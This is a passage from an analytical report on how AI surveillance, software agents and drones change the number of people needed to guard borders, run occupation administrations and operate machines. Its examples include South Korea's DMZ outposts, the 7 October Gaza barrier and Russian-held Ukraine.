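Nothing suggests that the screening system has let the army post fewer soldiers. The government was badly short of troops in 2024 and began conscription, aiming for about 5,000 recruits a month. That December, a BBC study found that the army fully controlled only about a fifth of the country. The army has since regained some ground, partly because of conscripts, air strikes and drones. The system can make searches more productive where the army already controls the roads and hotels, but it is no use in towns the army has lost. Soldiers can also take bribes to let wanted people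 through, even if the system flags them.

### Towers on the US border

The United States has spent years putting camera and radar towers along its border with Mexico. When the towers detect a group in the desert, an agent decides whether it consists of migrants, ranchers or cows, and other agents drive out to meet it. Most of the people detected want to avoid a fight, unlike the attackers that sensors in Korea and at the Gaza fence are meant to detect.

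Even detection took a long time to get right. The US government spent about $1 billion on SBInet, an early surveillance network that covered only 53 miles of Arizona, and cancelled it in 2011. In February 2021 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the border agency had deployed about 28 percent of the surveillance and tunnel-detection equipment it had planned, after receiving nearly $700 million since 2017. Most sectors on the Mexican border still relied mainly on agents to detect people crossing.

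The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, could not establish how much the towers helped. In 2017 it found that agents' records of which equipment had contributed to an arrest were unreliable. Agents in the Rio Grande Valley, for example, had credited a type of tower their sector did not have.

Newer towers need much less attention. Those built by the defence company Anduril use software to tell people from animals and vehicles, and alert an agent only when something relevant appears. About 300 were in place by late 2024. They can save a good deal of time for people who used to watch screens and for patrols that used to drive around looking for footprints.

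But agents still have to reach the people the towers detect. The Department of Homeland Security counted roughly 600,000 "got-aways" in the 2022 fiscal year, meaning people who escaped after crossing illegally but left some sign, such as camera footage or footprints. Many agents were busy processing asylum seekers at the time. In 2023 the inspector general reported that staffing had stayed about the same while the workload grew. Better cameras would mainly have raised the 2022 count, because too few agents were free to pursue the people detected.

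Crossings have since fallen sharply, mainly because of changes in asylum policy and enforcement, so more agents should be available for each alarm. But Congress did not treat the towers as a reason to employ fewer people. A law it passed in 2025 provided about $6 billion for border technology and also paid for 3,000 more Border Patrol agents.

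## Guarding sites and lines

Guarding looks like the easiest of the five functions to automate. The site does not move, so engineers can choose where each camera goes and test it in every season. Intruders are rare, and there are few innocent reasons to climb a fence at night. People also do the work badly because it is so dull, and a sentry who has seen nothing for three months will probably be inattentive when an intruder comes.

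A sentry moved to a control room still gets bored, and now has too many cameras to watch. Cities have installed cameras faster than they have hired people to watch them, so the screens rotate through the feeds. *AI-based Selective Monitoring System* (2023), from Korea's Smart City Solutions, explains that operators are slow to notice incidents that happen while a camera's feed is off screen. Software can watch every feed all the time and show the operator only those with a person in them.

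People still have to judge the alarms and respond to them, and the number needed for a long fence usually depends on how close responders must be. Suppose an intruder needs ten minutes to get over a 100-kilometre fence and disappear. A team driving at 30 kilometres an hour can travel five kilometres in either direction in that time, so it can cover ten kilometres of fence. The whole fence then needs ten teams of six, or 300 people, because filling each post around the clock takes five. If the intruder needs only two minutes, each team can cover only two kilometres, and the fence needs 50 teams, or 1,500 people. Cameras that detect this faster intruder eight minutes earlier would reduce the number of people needed by 1,200, far more than the number who used to watch the screens.

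### Bases, warehouses and prisons

Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida began using four-legged patrol robots around 2021. They walk through remote and swampy parts of the base and send live video to staff in its operations centre. The base's security managers presented them as a way to patrol those areas while guards continued working elsewhere. This gives the base more patrols with the same number of guards.

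A robot in a public place may not replace even one guard. In 2023, New York's police rented a wheeled robot for about $9 an hour and used it to patrol the Times Square subway station at night. Police officers accompanied it, and the trial ended after a few months.

A locked warehouse suits machines much better, because nobody should be inside at night. Cameras and a loudspeaker can replace the night guard, while an operator in another city watches dozens of warehouses and calls the police if someone breaks in. The company can do without the guard because publicly funded police respond, whereas an army holding a hostile city has to provide that response itself. Even in peaceful places, cheap cameras have not eliminated guards. The United States employed well over a million security guards in 2023, slightly more than in 2013, although it also had more sites to guard.

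Military bases have had trouble with both guards and cameras. Civilians got into several South Korean bases in early 2020. Yang reports in *The Military Removing Barbed Wire While Bases Are Breached* that one of them, a 57-year-old man, entered an anti-aircraft position that helps protect Seoul, and that a camera recorded him. South Korea now wants fewer soldiers on guard duty. In the master's thesis *A Study on the Development Method for Security Supporting System*, 성 (2024) expects much of the guarding of ammunition depots to shift to sensors or civilian staff. The defence ministry also plans to hire private companies to guard more of its rear bases, which would require fewer soldiers but still need human guards.

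Prisons have automated some routine work too. South Korea developed corridor robots for a trial at a prison in Pohang in 2012, mainly to reduce officers' workload at night. The robots were meant to detect unusual behaviour and let prisoners talk to an officer, but the developers stressed that the machines would not tackle violent inmates. There is little sign that such robots have since replaced prison officers. Singapore's prisons use face recognition to count inmates, and want officers to spend the time this saves on rehabilitation.

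A prison can get through an ordinary night with few officers because most prisoners are locked in their cells. A riot requires many more officers, but they can come from elsewhere. When prisoners took over several wings of Birmingham prison in England in December 2016, specially trained officers from other prisons needed more than 12 hours to regain control. The outer wall kept the prisoners in while the teams assembled. A site can safely rely on a distant response force if its walls can hold until the force arrives.

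### South Korea's border outposts

In April 2026, South Korea's Defence Minister Ahn Gyu-back announced a plan to cut the number of border guards from 22,000 to about 6,000 by 2040. The plan concerns the general outposts, a line of guard positions just south of the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ), which is four kilometres wide and runs along the whole 248-kilometre border with North Korea.

The other 16,000 are to move to the rear as response forces. On paper, the plan therefore hardly reduces the number of soldiers, since the same people would wait behind the fence instead of standing along it. They could train together and go wherever the cameras detected trouble, which is probably a better use of them.

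The army is shrinking regardless of AI, because South Koreans have had so few children. It fell from about 560,000 active troops in 2019 to 450,000 in July 2025, according to Stars and Stripes. The Korea Times' *Defense minister pushes military overhaul to address troop shortage* reports that the yearly intake of conscripts could drop from 220,000 in 2025 to around 160,000. Ahn called it "physically impossible" to keep lining up troops along the fence as before. AI may let the smaller army keep watching the same border.

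Some of the work will also pass to other people. Besides the private guards for rear bases, the ministry wants the Coast Guard to take over watching the coast. It also wants about 50,000 technical specialists to operate advanced weapons. Few of them would work on the border, but they are evidence that a more automated army still needs many people.

The army also plans to change who guards the fence. At present, brigades from the front-line divisions take turns. Hwang (2026), in *Army plans new GOP security units as border surveillance shifts toward AI*, reports that the 5th and 22nd Infantry Divisions will each get a dedicated border-guard group on 1 October 2027. If these work well, the army will set up larger border-guard brigades at corps level. The combat units stationed behind the outposts could then concentrate on training. Permanent guards should also learn their sensors better than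 soldiers who serve one rotation.

The machines are not ready yet. At an exercise in October 2026, the army flew 19 reconnaissance drones, and an AI system recommended weapons to a battalion commander, who ordered the strikes. Army leaders at the exercise acknowledged that they were short of operators and had trouble getting different systems to work together, according to *Recon, suicide drones spot targets, strike in Army's future warfare drill* (Bahk, 2026).

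Patrolling inside the DMZ is especially difficult. A North Korean mine injured three South Korean soldiers there in September 2026, and the army's chief of staff, Kim Kyu-ha, said robots and drones should go in instead. But a robot that strayed across the demarcation line could cause an incident with North Korea. Kim wants thorough tests first and expects the change to take time (Bahk, 2026, *Army chief proposes deploying robots in DMZ in talks with Brunson*).

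The military's shortage of AI chips is unlikely to decide how many guards the fence needs, because a program that picks out people in video can run on a small computer near the camera. The military estimates that it needs about 50,000 graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, and the defence ministry has around 500. Asia Economy's *Only 1% of Needed GPUs Secured, No Place to Store Them* adds that the ministry's data centres have little room for more and that security rules bar it from using commercial cloud services. However, the 50,000 seems to cover the military's AI plans in general, and the ministry has until 2040.

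### Alarms that guards missed

South Korea's border had many sensors before it had AI, and they performed poorly. In the first half of 2020, the Joint Chiefs of Staff found that false alarms sounded every four and a half minutes on average at each company's outpost. Birds and strong wind could set them off. The equipment also malfunctioned 2,749 times in five years, or about 1.5 times a day. Yang notes in *Forward Area Modernization System Still Defective* that the Joint Chiefs wanted to justify buying a new system, so they had a reason to make the old one look bad.

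If the figure is even roughly right, though, it would explain why a guard might ignore the alarms. One alarm every four and a half minutes is 320 a day, or nearly 117,000 a year. If someone really crosses near a given outpost once in ten years, there are more than a million false alarms for each crossing, and a guard who ignores them all will almost always be right.

Guards have missed people whom the equipment had recorded. In July 2020 a 24-year-old defector swam back to North Korea from Ganghwa Island, west of Seoul. Yang reports in *Captured 7 Times on Military Surveillance Equipment During Defection to North Korea* that military equipment picked him up seven times, but the sentries took him for floating debris.

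In February 2021 a North Korean fisherman swam south for nearly six hours and came ashore near Goseong, on the east coast. He appeared on military cameras ten times, and guards missed him eight times. Two alarms sounded soon after he landed, but nobody acted on them (Ditzler and Chang, 2021, *South Korean military report faults border guards for overlooking North Korean defector*). He then walked through a drain under the coastal fence. A guard noticed him on a screen about three hours after he landed, and troops took another three hours to catch him.

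Kyunghyang Shinmun's *A North Korean Defector Was Caught on Surveillance Cameras 10 Times* describes two problems that cameras alone would not have fixed. The unit had not maintained the drain because it was missing from the unit's inspection list. The division also had to guard twice as much ground as other front-line divisions and had no brigade in reserve.

On New Year's Day 2022, cameras recorded someone climbing the border fence and an alarm went off, but the six soldiers who responded found no trace of anyone. The soldier watching the screen had not recognised the climber, according to Asia Economy's *The Military Didn't Know About the Defection for 3 Hours*. Officers could not find the moment in the recording at first because the video's clock was wrong. When a thermal camera later picked the person up again, they assumed he was a defector coming south, but he was going north and got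 away, the Associated Press reported. He was probably a former gymnast who had climbed the fences in the other direction in late 2020.

Better software would help with most of these mistakes. It can distinguish a bird from a man far more reliably than a sensor that reacts to a shaking fence, and its accuracy does not drop over a long shift. Cutting false alarms by 99 percent would leave about three a day at each outpost, few enough for a guard to take every one seriously. A program that followed the climber from camera to camera could also have shown the six soldiers which way he went. South Korea has started to adopt such software. AI has analysed footage since January 2025 at the 22nd Division, which guards the eastern end of the border, according to *South Korea Unveils AI-Powered Surveillance System for Army Border Security* (2025).

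These failures are weak evidence against the plan to cut the guards, because the machines detected most of what mattered and people misjudged it. But each case involved one unarmed person trying to avoid attention, and the border must also be defended against people who attack the cameras first.

### The Gaza barrier on 7 October 2023

Israel's barrier around Gaza had an underground wall with sensors to detect tunnelling and, above it, a fairly light fence with cameras and remote-controlled machine guns. According to an analysis by JISS, an Israeli security think tank, the planners seem to have expected unarmed crowds or small groups of commandos. DW reports that after the fighting of May 2021, the army said the underground barrier had reduced infiltration to a minimum. The army may well have been right about tunnels, because Hamas did not use any to cross the border on 7 October.

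The army published its main inquiries into the attack in February 2025. Zitun reports in *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* that they found the army had posted fewer troops along the border because it was confident in the barrier. Machines had therefore replaced some soldiers on this border well before the attack.

JTA's *The IDF just released its report on Oct. 7* (2025) gives the number of soldiers on the border that morning as 767, against more than 5,000 attackers. Ynet's *Minute by minute, IDF orders issued in response to 1st wave* gives 671 soldiers, in four battalions. The attackers came in several waves, so the soldiers did not face them all at once, but they were still badly outnumbered. It was a Saturday and a holiday, and at Nahal Oz, a base near the fence, the army allowed units to send about half their combat soldiers home at weekends. The base's watchtowers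 were empty and their machine guns were in storage, according to Ynet's *Lone guard, breached fence, abandoned posts*.

Hamas began by attacking the equipment. *The October 7 Hamas attack* (Carchidi, 2023) describes how small drones dropped explosives on the generators of communications towers and on some of the remote-controlled guns. Snipers shot at cameras and at the guns' exposed ammunition boxes. Hamas also jammed communications from the army's regional headquarters. Soldiers monitoring the border remotely lost their camera feeds and alarms just as thousands of people were coming through the fence with bulldozers, pickup trucks and motorbikes.

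Cameras and remote guns often share masts, power and communications, so an attacker who knows where these are can disable many devices at once. Sentries would also have been in great danger, but shooting one would not stop the others from keeping watch.

The response then failed as well. According to *Israel's army admits failures on Oct. 7* (Goldenberg, 2025), attackers reached important road junctions and fought the troops coming to help. Most of the roughly 1,200 people killed that day died in the first three hours, when the attackers met little resistance. The Gaza Division, which was responsible for the border, was out of action for nearly ten hours, and the general staff did not realise this at the time. With the division's command in trouble, the army largely had to guess where to send help.

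### Did the technology fail?

Many analysts blame intelligence and planning instead. The JISS analysis argues that the barrier was built for small raids and faced an entirely different kind of attack. With even a few days' warning, the army would have put more soldiers on the border, and they could have destroyed the attackers, who had no armour. Carchidi similarly calls the disaster a human strategic error, because the equipment did roughly what its designers intended until Hamas attacked it.

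The army's inquiries support much of this. Southern Command's worst-case scenario was about 70 infiltrators from two places. Another official told Goldenberg that planners had imagined an invasion through up to eight points, but Hamas had more than 60 routes. Intelligence officers had at least ten warning signs over two years, but believed Hamas did not want a war. Even after the attack began, the army's chief of staff first asked about a tunnel, according to Israel National News' *October 7 invasion*.

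Intelligence was probably the larger failure, since a correct warning would have prevented most of the deaths. But relying on the barrier also contributed, because the army had used it to justify a small garrison, and a line with few soldiers depends much more on warning than a line with many. A later review for the army's new chief of staff found weaknesses in intelligence, operational concepts, early-warning systems and defensive infrastructure, as The Media Line's *IDF Review Outlines Chain of Failures on October 7* reports.

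It is also unclear how much the technology itself led the army to cut troops. Israel wanted more soldiers in the West Bank, and Carchidi points out that it may have cut troops on the Gaza border for that reason and trusted the sensors because it had to. South Korea could easily come to trust its machines in the same way, since it is running out of conscripts and needs the machines to work.

### Guarding against the worst day

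More soldiers would have helped on 7 October, but a permanent garrison large enough to stop the attack without warning would have been very expensive. Twice as many soldiers would still have been outnumbered by more than three to one. Keeping 5,000 soldiers awake and ready on the border at all times would take 10,000 working twelve-hour shifts, plus more to cover leave. Nearly all of them would have had nothing to do for years. Cameras make it even harder to justify paying for such a garrison, because they work so well on ordinary days that the soldiers look unnecessary.

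Israel has since committed many more troops. Four battalions were guarding the border that morning, and by October 2026 it had two divisions along the Yellow Line inside Gaza, although guarding is only part of their work. The inquiries also recommended special units to prepare for large surprise attacks.

Critics of the Korean plan often cite Gaza. Koo (2026), in *Even in the AI era, a strong military is essential*, argues that North Korea is far stronger than Hamas and that AI cannot respond immediately to a surprise attack. Both points are true, but 22,000 guards spread along 248 kilometres could not stop the North Korean army either. They can raise the alarm and delay an attack while the combat units behind them get ready. Even 6,000 guards would be about 24 per kilometre, compared with roughly 13 on the Gaza border on 7 October. South Korea also has a mined strip in front of its guards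 and divisions behind them.

The plan's safety therefore depends mostly on the 16,000 soldiers due to move to the rear. If they stay there, well trained and close enough to help, South Korea could have a better defence than it has now. But the army will be short of people every year until 2040, and soldiers held in reserve are an obvious source of replacements. A future government could cut them one battalion at a time without any visible change at the fence, until the border had too few troops behind it, much as Israel's did in 2023.

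The response force also has to learn about the attack and get there. Koo wants the army to prepare routes so that troops from the second line can reach the fence in an emergency. Choi (2026), in *South Korean Military-AI Integration*, warns that electronic attacks could disrupt networked AI systems, and that striking one hub might paralyse the whole command system. Separate communication lines and a few soldiers on site who can report by radio would make this less likely. Treating a sudden loss of cameras as an attack until someone has checked would also help, although bad weather would then cause many wasted trips.

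A force holding a hostile province would face smaller attacks than Israel did, but at many more sites. Cameras would let it remove most sentries from its power stations and depots, since most of these sites are quiet on any given night. It could not cut its response teams in the same way, because insurgents choose when to attack and can strike several sites at once.

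## Running the administration

Guards can keep attackers out of a power station, but someone also has to run it, bill its customers and pay its engineers. Administrators do this kind of work for a whole territory. They handle registers, permits, courts and taxes, pay salaries and pensions, keep the water running and teach children. All of this helps a force hold the territory. Soldiers can use the register to check who should be living in a house, and a pensioner who depends on the government's money has a reason not to defy it.

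Occupiers have mostly relied on local officials to run the administration. These officials already know the work, and most keep doing it after a foreign army arrives because they need their pay and their neighbours need water. The yardstick of 20 security personnel per thousand residents excludes these officials, although a force could hardly hold a province for long without them.

### A few thousand Germans

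Germany governed much of western Europe in this way during the Second World War. According to a New Yorker review that Granneman (2006) quotes, the historian Tony Judt wrote that 1,500 Germans, with the help of 6,000 German police, administered France, a country of about 40 million people. The German administration in the Netherlands had 1,596 officials in 1941 and grew to about 2,000, a figure that Lernen aus der Geschichte, a German website for history teachers, also gives.

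Germany had one administrator for every 27,000 residents in France and one for every 4,500 in the Netherlands. The two counts may not cover the same jobs, and Germany occupied only part of France until November 1942. But a real difference would make sense, because the two administrations had different aims. EHRI's *General Introduction Part II* explains that the German army ran occupied France because it planned to invade Britain from there, while a civilian administration dominated by the SS and the Nazi Party ran the Netherlands, much as in Norway. The army mainly wanted order and industrial output. The party also wanted to turn the Dutch into Nazis, which took closer supervision.

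Local officials did most of the routine work in all these countries, including persecution. French police arrested about 13,000 Jews in and around Paris in two days of July 1942. Norway's Ministry of Police ordered 700 rubber stamps with the letter J in December 1941, according to Statistics Norway's *Jewish persecution during World War II*. Local police stations used them to mark Jews' papers, and the police arrested the Jews in 1942.

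Denmark got the lightest supervision. Its king and government stayed in office, as the Neuengamme Memorial's *Denmark under German Occupation* describes. According to prosecutors' evidence in the Nuremberg Trials Project, Germany set up no formal occupation authority there and worked largely through its diplomats.

Germany also had large armies in these countries, so it did not hold them with a few thousand people alone. According to Jensen's *Wie die Made im Speck?*, the port of Esbjerg had about 32,500 residents and, for most of the occupation, 3,000 to 4,000 German soldiers, or around 100 per thousand residents. This was five times the usual yardstick. The soldiers were there mainly because of the airfield and the coast. Danish police kept order in the town, but every official who dealt with the Germans knew that the soldiers were nearby.

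### What the borrowed officials could refuse

Relying on local officials gave those officials some power over the occupier. On the day of the invasion, a German consul asked Esbjerg's police chief, Børge Hebo, to help seize the archives of the British and French consuls. Hebo telephoned the justice ministry and then refused, citing Germany's promise to respect Danish neutrality. The consul accepted his refusal. According to Jensen, later German commanders grew increasingly frustrated as Hebo stalled on their complaints about residents' behaviour.

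Germany put up with such officials because replacing them would have been expensive. *Swords or Shields?* (Hollander 2011) argues that it often accepted partial obedience to lower the cost of governing. Leaders who helped with the war effort could stall on other demands. Germany deported no Jews from Denmark until the Danish government stopped cooperating in August 1943. In the Netherlands, where German rule was more direct, it deported or killed 67 percent of Jews. Bargaining helps explain the three years without deportations from Denmark, but the gap between the two countries also exists because most Danish Jews escaped by boat to neutral Sweden in October 1943.

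Lammers's *Collaboreren op niveau* compares German occupations by the rank of the local people who cooperated. Other things being equal, both sides gained more or suffered less when those people ranked higher, but the political and moral risks for the occupied country could also be greater.

The arrangement in Denmark broke down when residents stopped cooperating. A strike in Esbjerg in August 1943 set off a wave of others, and the government resigned. The Gestapo, Germany's secret police, began hunting saboteurs itself the next month. In 1944 Germany deported about 2,000 Danish police officers and set up a new corps to replace the police.

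Most of Norway's teachers had also resisted, refusing in 1942 to join a Nazi teachers' union. The government arrested about 1,000 and sent many of them to forced labour in the Arctic, but it could not replace them and gave up the plan.

### Who runs the offices in Russian-held Ukraine

Russia has also used local officials, but it relies on them less and less. Petrov (2025) found in *The “Donbasisation” of Russia* that just under half of the top officials in the occupied regions were local in 2024. In Donetsk and Luhansk, these local officials came from groups that had held power since 2014. In Kherson and Zaporizhzhia, they were mainly Ukrainian officials who had changed sides.

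Ukraine Media Center's *Russians are replacing Ukrainians in leadership positions in the occupied territories* (2026) presents a newspaper's study, which found that Russian citizens' share of executive bodies rose from 3 percent in 2014 to 35 percent in 2026. The two studies don't cover the same posts, but both describe Russians replacing locals. Euromaidan Press' *From proxies to puppets* reports that Moscow is also adding "curators" to supervise every branch of the occupation administration.

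Bringing in officials from outside is expensive. Petrov reports that each Russian region sponsors part of the occupied territory and sends staff there, often for a few months at double pay. Officials who take longer posts can earn two to three times what they would in Russia. They stay for about 18 months on average, so many probably leave soon after learning which local contractors steal.

Russia would presumably have used more local staff if it could. The researcher Serhii Danylov says it expected to consolidate its control of Zaporizhzhia and Kherson in nine months but took three and a half years, and eventually had to bring in Russians (Euromaidan Press' *Children informing on parents, teachers beaten, collaborators later jailed*).

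Local officials have good reasons not to work for an occupier. SCEEUS's *Occupation, Collaboration and Resistance in Ukraine* notes that resistance members have assassinated collaborators in Melitopol. Ukrainian law also makes it a crime to hold a post in the occupation administration, and critics complain that the law covers even firefighters who keep working.

Like the Nazi Party in the Netherlands, Russia also wants much more than a population that stays quiet. It is trying to turn Ukrainians into Russians, so it needs teachers and school directors who believe in the project or at least pretend to.

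Hundreds of Russian officials have passed through the territories, by Petrov's account, which is enough to fill senior posts but hardly enough to do the clerical work. About 1.5 million residents receive Russian pensions and benefits, and more than 40,000 Ukrainian companies have had to re-register under Russian law, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Builds Coercive State Apparatus in Ukraine’s Occupied Territories*. Local clerks presumably still process much of this paperwork.

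Residents have little choice about dealing with these offices. A decree of March 2025 gave them until 10 September to take a Russian passport or otherwise "settle their legal status". SCEEUS reports that people without a Russian passport can lose access to healthcare, their property and their job, and that Russia can deport them. The authorities can also declare a home abandoned and give it to someone else. In September 2025 Russia introduced Max, an app that combines messaging, banking and public services and passes data to the state's surveillance system. A resident who uses it to claim a pension may therefore also reveal to the state who their friends are.

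An administration needs few personnel to make people comply if it can withhold things they depend on. For example, an official can stop a diabetic's insulin instead of sending eight soldiers to their door.

### What AI agents can do in an office

Administration differs from the other four functions because the response is often just a change in a record, so machines can complete all three steps of some administrative tasks. For example, software can detect that a shop reports half the sales its card payments suggest, decide that the owner owes tax, and take the money from the owner's bank account.

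An AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, can now do most of a pension clerk's desk work. It can read an application in any widely spoken language, compare it with the registers, ask for a missing document, calculate the amount and write the decision. Translation would be especially useful to a foreign occupier, because its officials could read every file without trusting a local interpreter.

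Other tasks need physical work or local knowledge. In the summer of 2025, homes in Russian-held Donetsk had running water for only a few hours every three days. The war had wrecked the canal that supplied the city, and old pipes leaked. Software can estimate where a pipe is leaking, but a crew has to dig up the street to fix it. Satellite images can show a tax office that someone has built a house, but not that its cellar floods every spring or that two families claim the land.

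AI could do some of a teacher's work, but somebody would still have to look after young children until their parents come home. An AI tutor can explain fractions well, and remote lessons evidently worry the Russian authorities, who punish families whose children attend Ukrainian classes online.

Suppose that each resident of a hypothetical province of a million people needs four decisions a year from an office, and that each decision takes a clerk 45 minutes. The work would take 3 million hours a year, or about 1,760 clerks working 1,700 hours each. If AI agents handle 80 percent of the cases and the rest are hard ones that take 90 minutes each, the province still needs about 700 clerks, around 1,060 fewer. But if it has 150,000 schoolchildren and one teacher for every 15, it also needs 10,000 teachers, and the agents replace few of them.

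### Have governments cut staff yet?

The Netherlands has the most ambitious current plan. In October 2026 it announced that it would cut 25,000 civil servants, about 15 percent, to save €3.5 billion a year from 2035 (The Straits Times' *Can AI replace government jobs?* (2026)). The cuts fall mainly on ministries, inspectorates and agencies, and spare the police and the armed forces (The Straits Times' *Dutch government plans to cut 25,000 jobs in AI-led overhaul* (2026)).

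The Dutch government's reduction of 25,000 full-time equivalents (FTEs) is still a target. The government also wants to abolish 500 rules a year, which would save work without any AI. EconoTimes' *Dutch Plan Estimates 25,000 Fewer Central-Government FTEs* (2026) reports that the government will present its detailed AI savings proposals only in early 2027, so the 25,000 can't yet be based on a list of jobs that AI agents will take over.

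Britain has measured time savings from AI in its civil service, but not a reduction in staff. In a trial with 20,000 civil servants in late 2024, users of an AI assistant reported saving 26 minutes a day. That is about 6 percent of a working day, which could in theory free some 1,200 full-time staff. But people are bad at estimating how much time they save, and when the business department evaluated its own trial, it found no evidence that the time saved had raised productivity. The assistant mostly drafted and summarised text, and agents that finish whole cases should save far more time.

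In *Government may need to rethink its search area*, Bolton and Ainsley (2026) argue that automating contact with citizens saves less than departments expect and that automating back-office work is more promising. They advise governments on such projects as consultants, but their point is plausible. An agent that processes a pension application saves most of a clerk's work on it, whereas a chatbot that explains how to apply saves a phone call.

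The US tax agency shrank quickly, losing about a quarter of its staff in the first half of 2025, and the Treasury secretary suggested that AI would help make up for the losses. But the administration was cutting staff across the government at the time, so the drop does not measure how many people AI could replace.

An occupier could automate faster than any of these governments because it could ignore unions, privacy law and appeals. It could also tolerate errors that would force a Dutch minister to resign. However, a pensioner who lost her income through such an error would have less reason to comply with the occupier.

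### An office that cannot strike

Software's lack of a conscience may matter more to a hated ruler than needing fewer clerks. Human officials can deliberately lose a file, warn a family before a raid, or all stay home on the same day. Car bombs and the prospect of prosecution by Ukraine can also deter them, but not an AI agent, which handles the thousandth deportation order as quickly as the first. If agents did the desk work, a ruler would no longer have to bargain with someone like Hebo about it, although police and soldiers could still refuse to carry out the decisions.

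This argument is strong for clerks. It also explains why AI would help Russia more than it would have helped Germany in Denmark. Danish officials were cheap and mostly cooperative, so replacing them would have saved Germany few of its own people. Russia could use AI agents to replace clerks it does not trust, or officials it has to send from Vologda at double pay.

But automation gives more power to the people who run the software. In September 2025, Albania appointed an AI system as a "minister" to keep corruption out of public tenders. Three months later, a court put the heads of the state agency that had developed it under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. A ruler can watch ten system administrators more closely than a thousand clerks, and can bring them from his own country. But each administrator can do much more damage than a clerk, and a leak from one could expose the whole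 register.

Technicians who work outside the office are harder to replace. Russia seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in March 2022 and pressed its staff to sign contracts with a Russian operator. By early 2024 about 4,500 people worked there, down from roughly 12,000 before the war. Some had fled, and the plant needed fewer staff because its reactors no longer produced electricity, but Russia still had to bring in its own specialists. A water company would be easier to staff than a nuclear plant, but its older workers may be the only people who know where many of the valves are.

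People can also put false information into the records before any software reads them. A doctor can certify a healthy man as unfit for military service, and a village head can report an occupied house as empty. Software can catch some of these lies by comparing records, since an empty house should not use much electricity. The doctor's lie will be harder to catch, because the only evidence may be the doctor's own examination.

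Older forms of sabotage have become less useful. In March 1943, Dutch resistance members set fire to Amsterdam's population registry. Sympathetic firefighters worked slowly and then used far more water than necessary, ruining many of the files that had not burned. The fire and water destroyed about 15 percent of the records. A digital register with copies in three cities would survive a similar attack on one site.

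Residents can also refuse to register, which leaves the software without data on them. This is hard to keep up when healthcare and wages depend on having a Russian passport, and most people in Russian-held Ukraine seem to have taken one. Their data are in the system, but the passport does not show whom they support, since someone who carries one can still hang up yellow ribbons at night as a sign of resistance.

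Refusal works better when many people join in and can live without the government's services for a while. In the late 1980s, residents of Beit Sahour, a small town in the occupied West Bank, stopped paying taxes to Israel, and many handed back their identity cards. In 1989 the Israeli army sealed off the town for about six weeks while tax collectors with military escorts went from house to house and took furniture, machines and cars. AI could have calculated every family's debt in seconds and emptied their bank accounts, but AI alone could not have removed goods from their homes.

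## How many people the machines need, and what is saved

Machines that replace soldiers and clerks still need people to support them. A drone needs people to fly it, charge its batteries, repair it and examine its pictures, and in a hostile area those people may need others to protect them. The crew ratio is the number of operators, repairers, analysts and protectors needed for each person a machine replaces. If machines replace ten guards and need three people to support them, the crew ratio is 0.3 and the force shrinks by seven. At a crew ratio of 1, the force stays the same size.

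### Eight people around one drone

Jack Watling argued in War on the Rocks in February 2024 that robots are likely to increase the number of people land forces need. In June 2022 he had travelled with a Ukrainian unit that wanted to film Russian positions. Its drone could fly by itself, but eight people had to drive into no-man's land with it, set up communications equipment and stay for several hours. The mission needed an operator, a technician and a communications specialist, and the others were there to keep them alive. Further back, electronic warfare specialists surveyed radio signals to plan the flight path, and analysts studied the pictures.

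Watling then imagines a squad of 12 infantry soldiers in three teams, equipped with a small drone and a tracked robot with a machine gun. Two of the teams still have to assault trenches and climb into buildings. The robot can do much of the third team's job, which is to keep firing at the enemy while the others move, and in tests such robots have fired more accurately than a human machine gunner. But someone has to stay with the robot because it judges situations badly, and a second person has to stay because nobody should be alone on a battlefield. The drone operator also needs someone with him, because he is wearing goggles or looking at a screen. The squad may therefore be much deadlier, but not necessarily smaller.

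Robots need more people for repairs. An ordinary machine-gun platoon can keep its weapons working with help from the battalion's armourer, but a platoon of robots also needs mechanics, software specialists and a towing crew.

By the 2010s, as many as 150 people worked on a single patrol by the Reaper, a large American drone. If they worked ordinary shifts, that was about 30 people at any one time. The Reaper had at first seemed to reduce the manpower needed, because three or four pairs of a pilot and a sensor operator could cover a long mission, and nobody had to stand by to rescue a pilot who had been shot down. But the drone could also intercept signals and film a much wider area than its crew was watching, and using the signals and footage took many analysts and technicians.

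These examples show that an "uncrewed" machine can need a large crew, but they are weaker evidence of how much manpower it saves, because they don't count the people it replaced. A patrol with 150 staff uses 0.3 staff per soldier replaced if it replaces 500 soldiers, and 3 if it replaces 50. The Reaper's staff also grew because the United States wanted more intelligence than before, and a force content with the old amount could have kept more of the saving.

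The squad is a better guide to holding a hostile city, where soldiers also have to enter buildings and take prisoners. Machines take over about a third of its work, but they need nearly one person to look after them for every person they replace. Much of that need comes from supervising the robot, and software has improved a great deal since early 2024, so fewer people may be needed now.

### One operator for many machines

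Fewer operators are needed if one person can run several machines. Richard Drake writes in RUSI's *One Operator, Many Platforms* that most cheap drones still take one operator each, and that Ukraine is unusual in managing with so few. He wants operators to give a group of drones a task, such as searching an area, while software plans the routes and keeps the drones from colliding. The operator would then only approve attacks and change the plan when necessary.

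Some Ukrainian units already work partly like this. A commander in Lasar's Group, a National Guard drone unit, told Livingstone in February 2026 that one pilot ran three drones and could run ten if the unit had more money. Mukhina's *One pilot, five bombers* (2026) reports that by August the group had assigned five bomber drones to a single pilot. In November, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence described a similar system for cargo drones in *Multi-drone control* (2026). The operator marks an area on a map, the drones fly there without GPS, and the operator steers each one by hand only in the last minutes.

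The battalion that uses this system doubled its deliveries within a month. The ministry does not mention any cut in staff, and the battalion presumably preferred more supplies at the front to fewer pilots. If its staff stayed the same, it could instead have made as many deliveries as before with half the people.

Software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer reduces the crew needed for a drone mission from nine people to three (a planner, a navigator and a drone operator), according to Defense One (2025), which interviewed the company's founder. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025) gives the same figures and describes a night attack with three drones. One found the target and plotted a route, and the others chose when to drop their bombs. If the nine-person crew was also for a three-drone mission, the software reduced the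 crew from three people per drone to one.

Software can also save labour when each pilot still flies one drone at a time. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that letting drones steer themselves to the target raises their hit rate from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. A pilot may then need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

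But having each operator fly more drones reduces only the number of operators. Ten drones with crews like the one Watling saw would take 80 people. If one operator flew all ten and nothing else changed, they would still take 71. Launching all ten from the same place would save far more people, because the drones could share technicians and guards, but a single Russian strike might then hit everyone.

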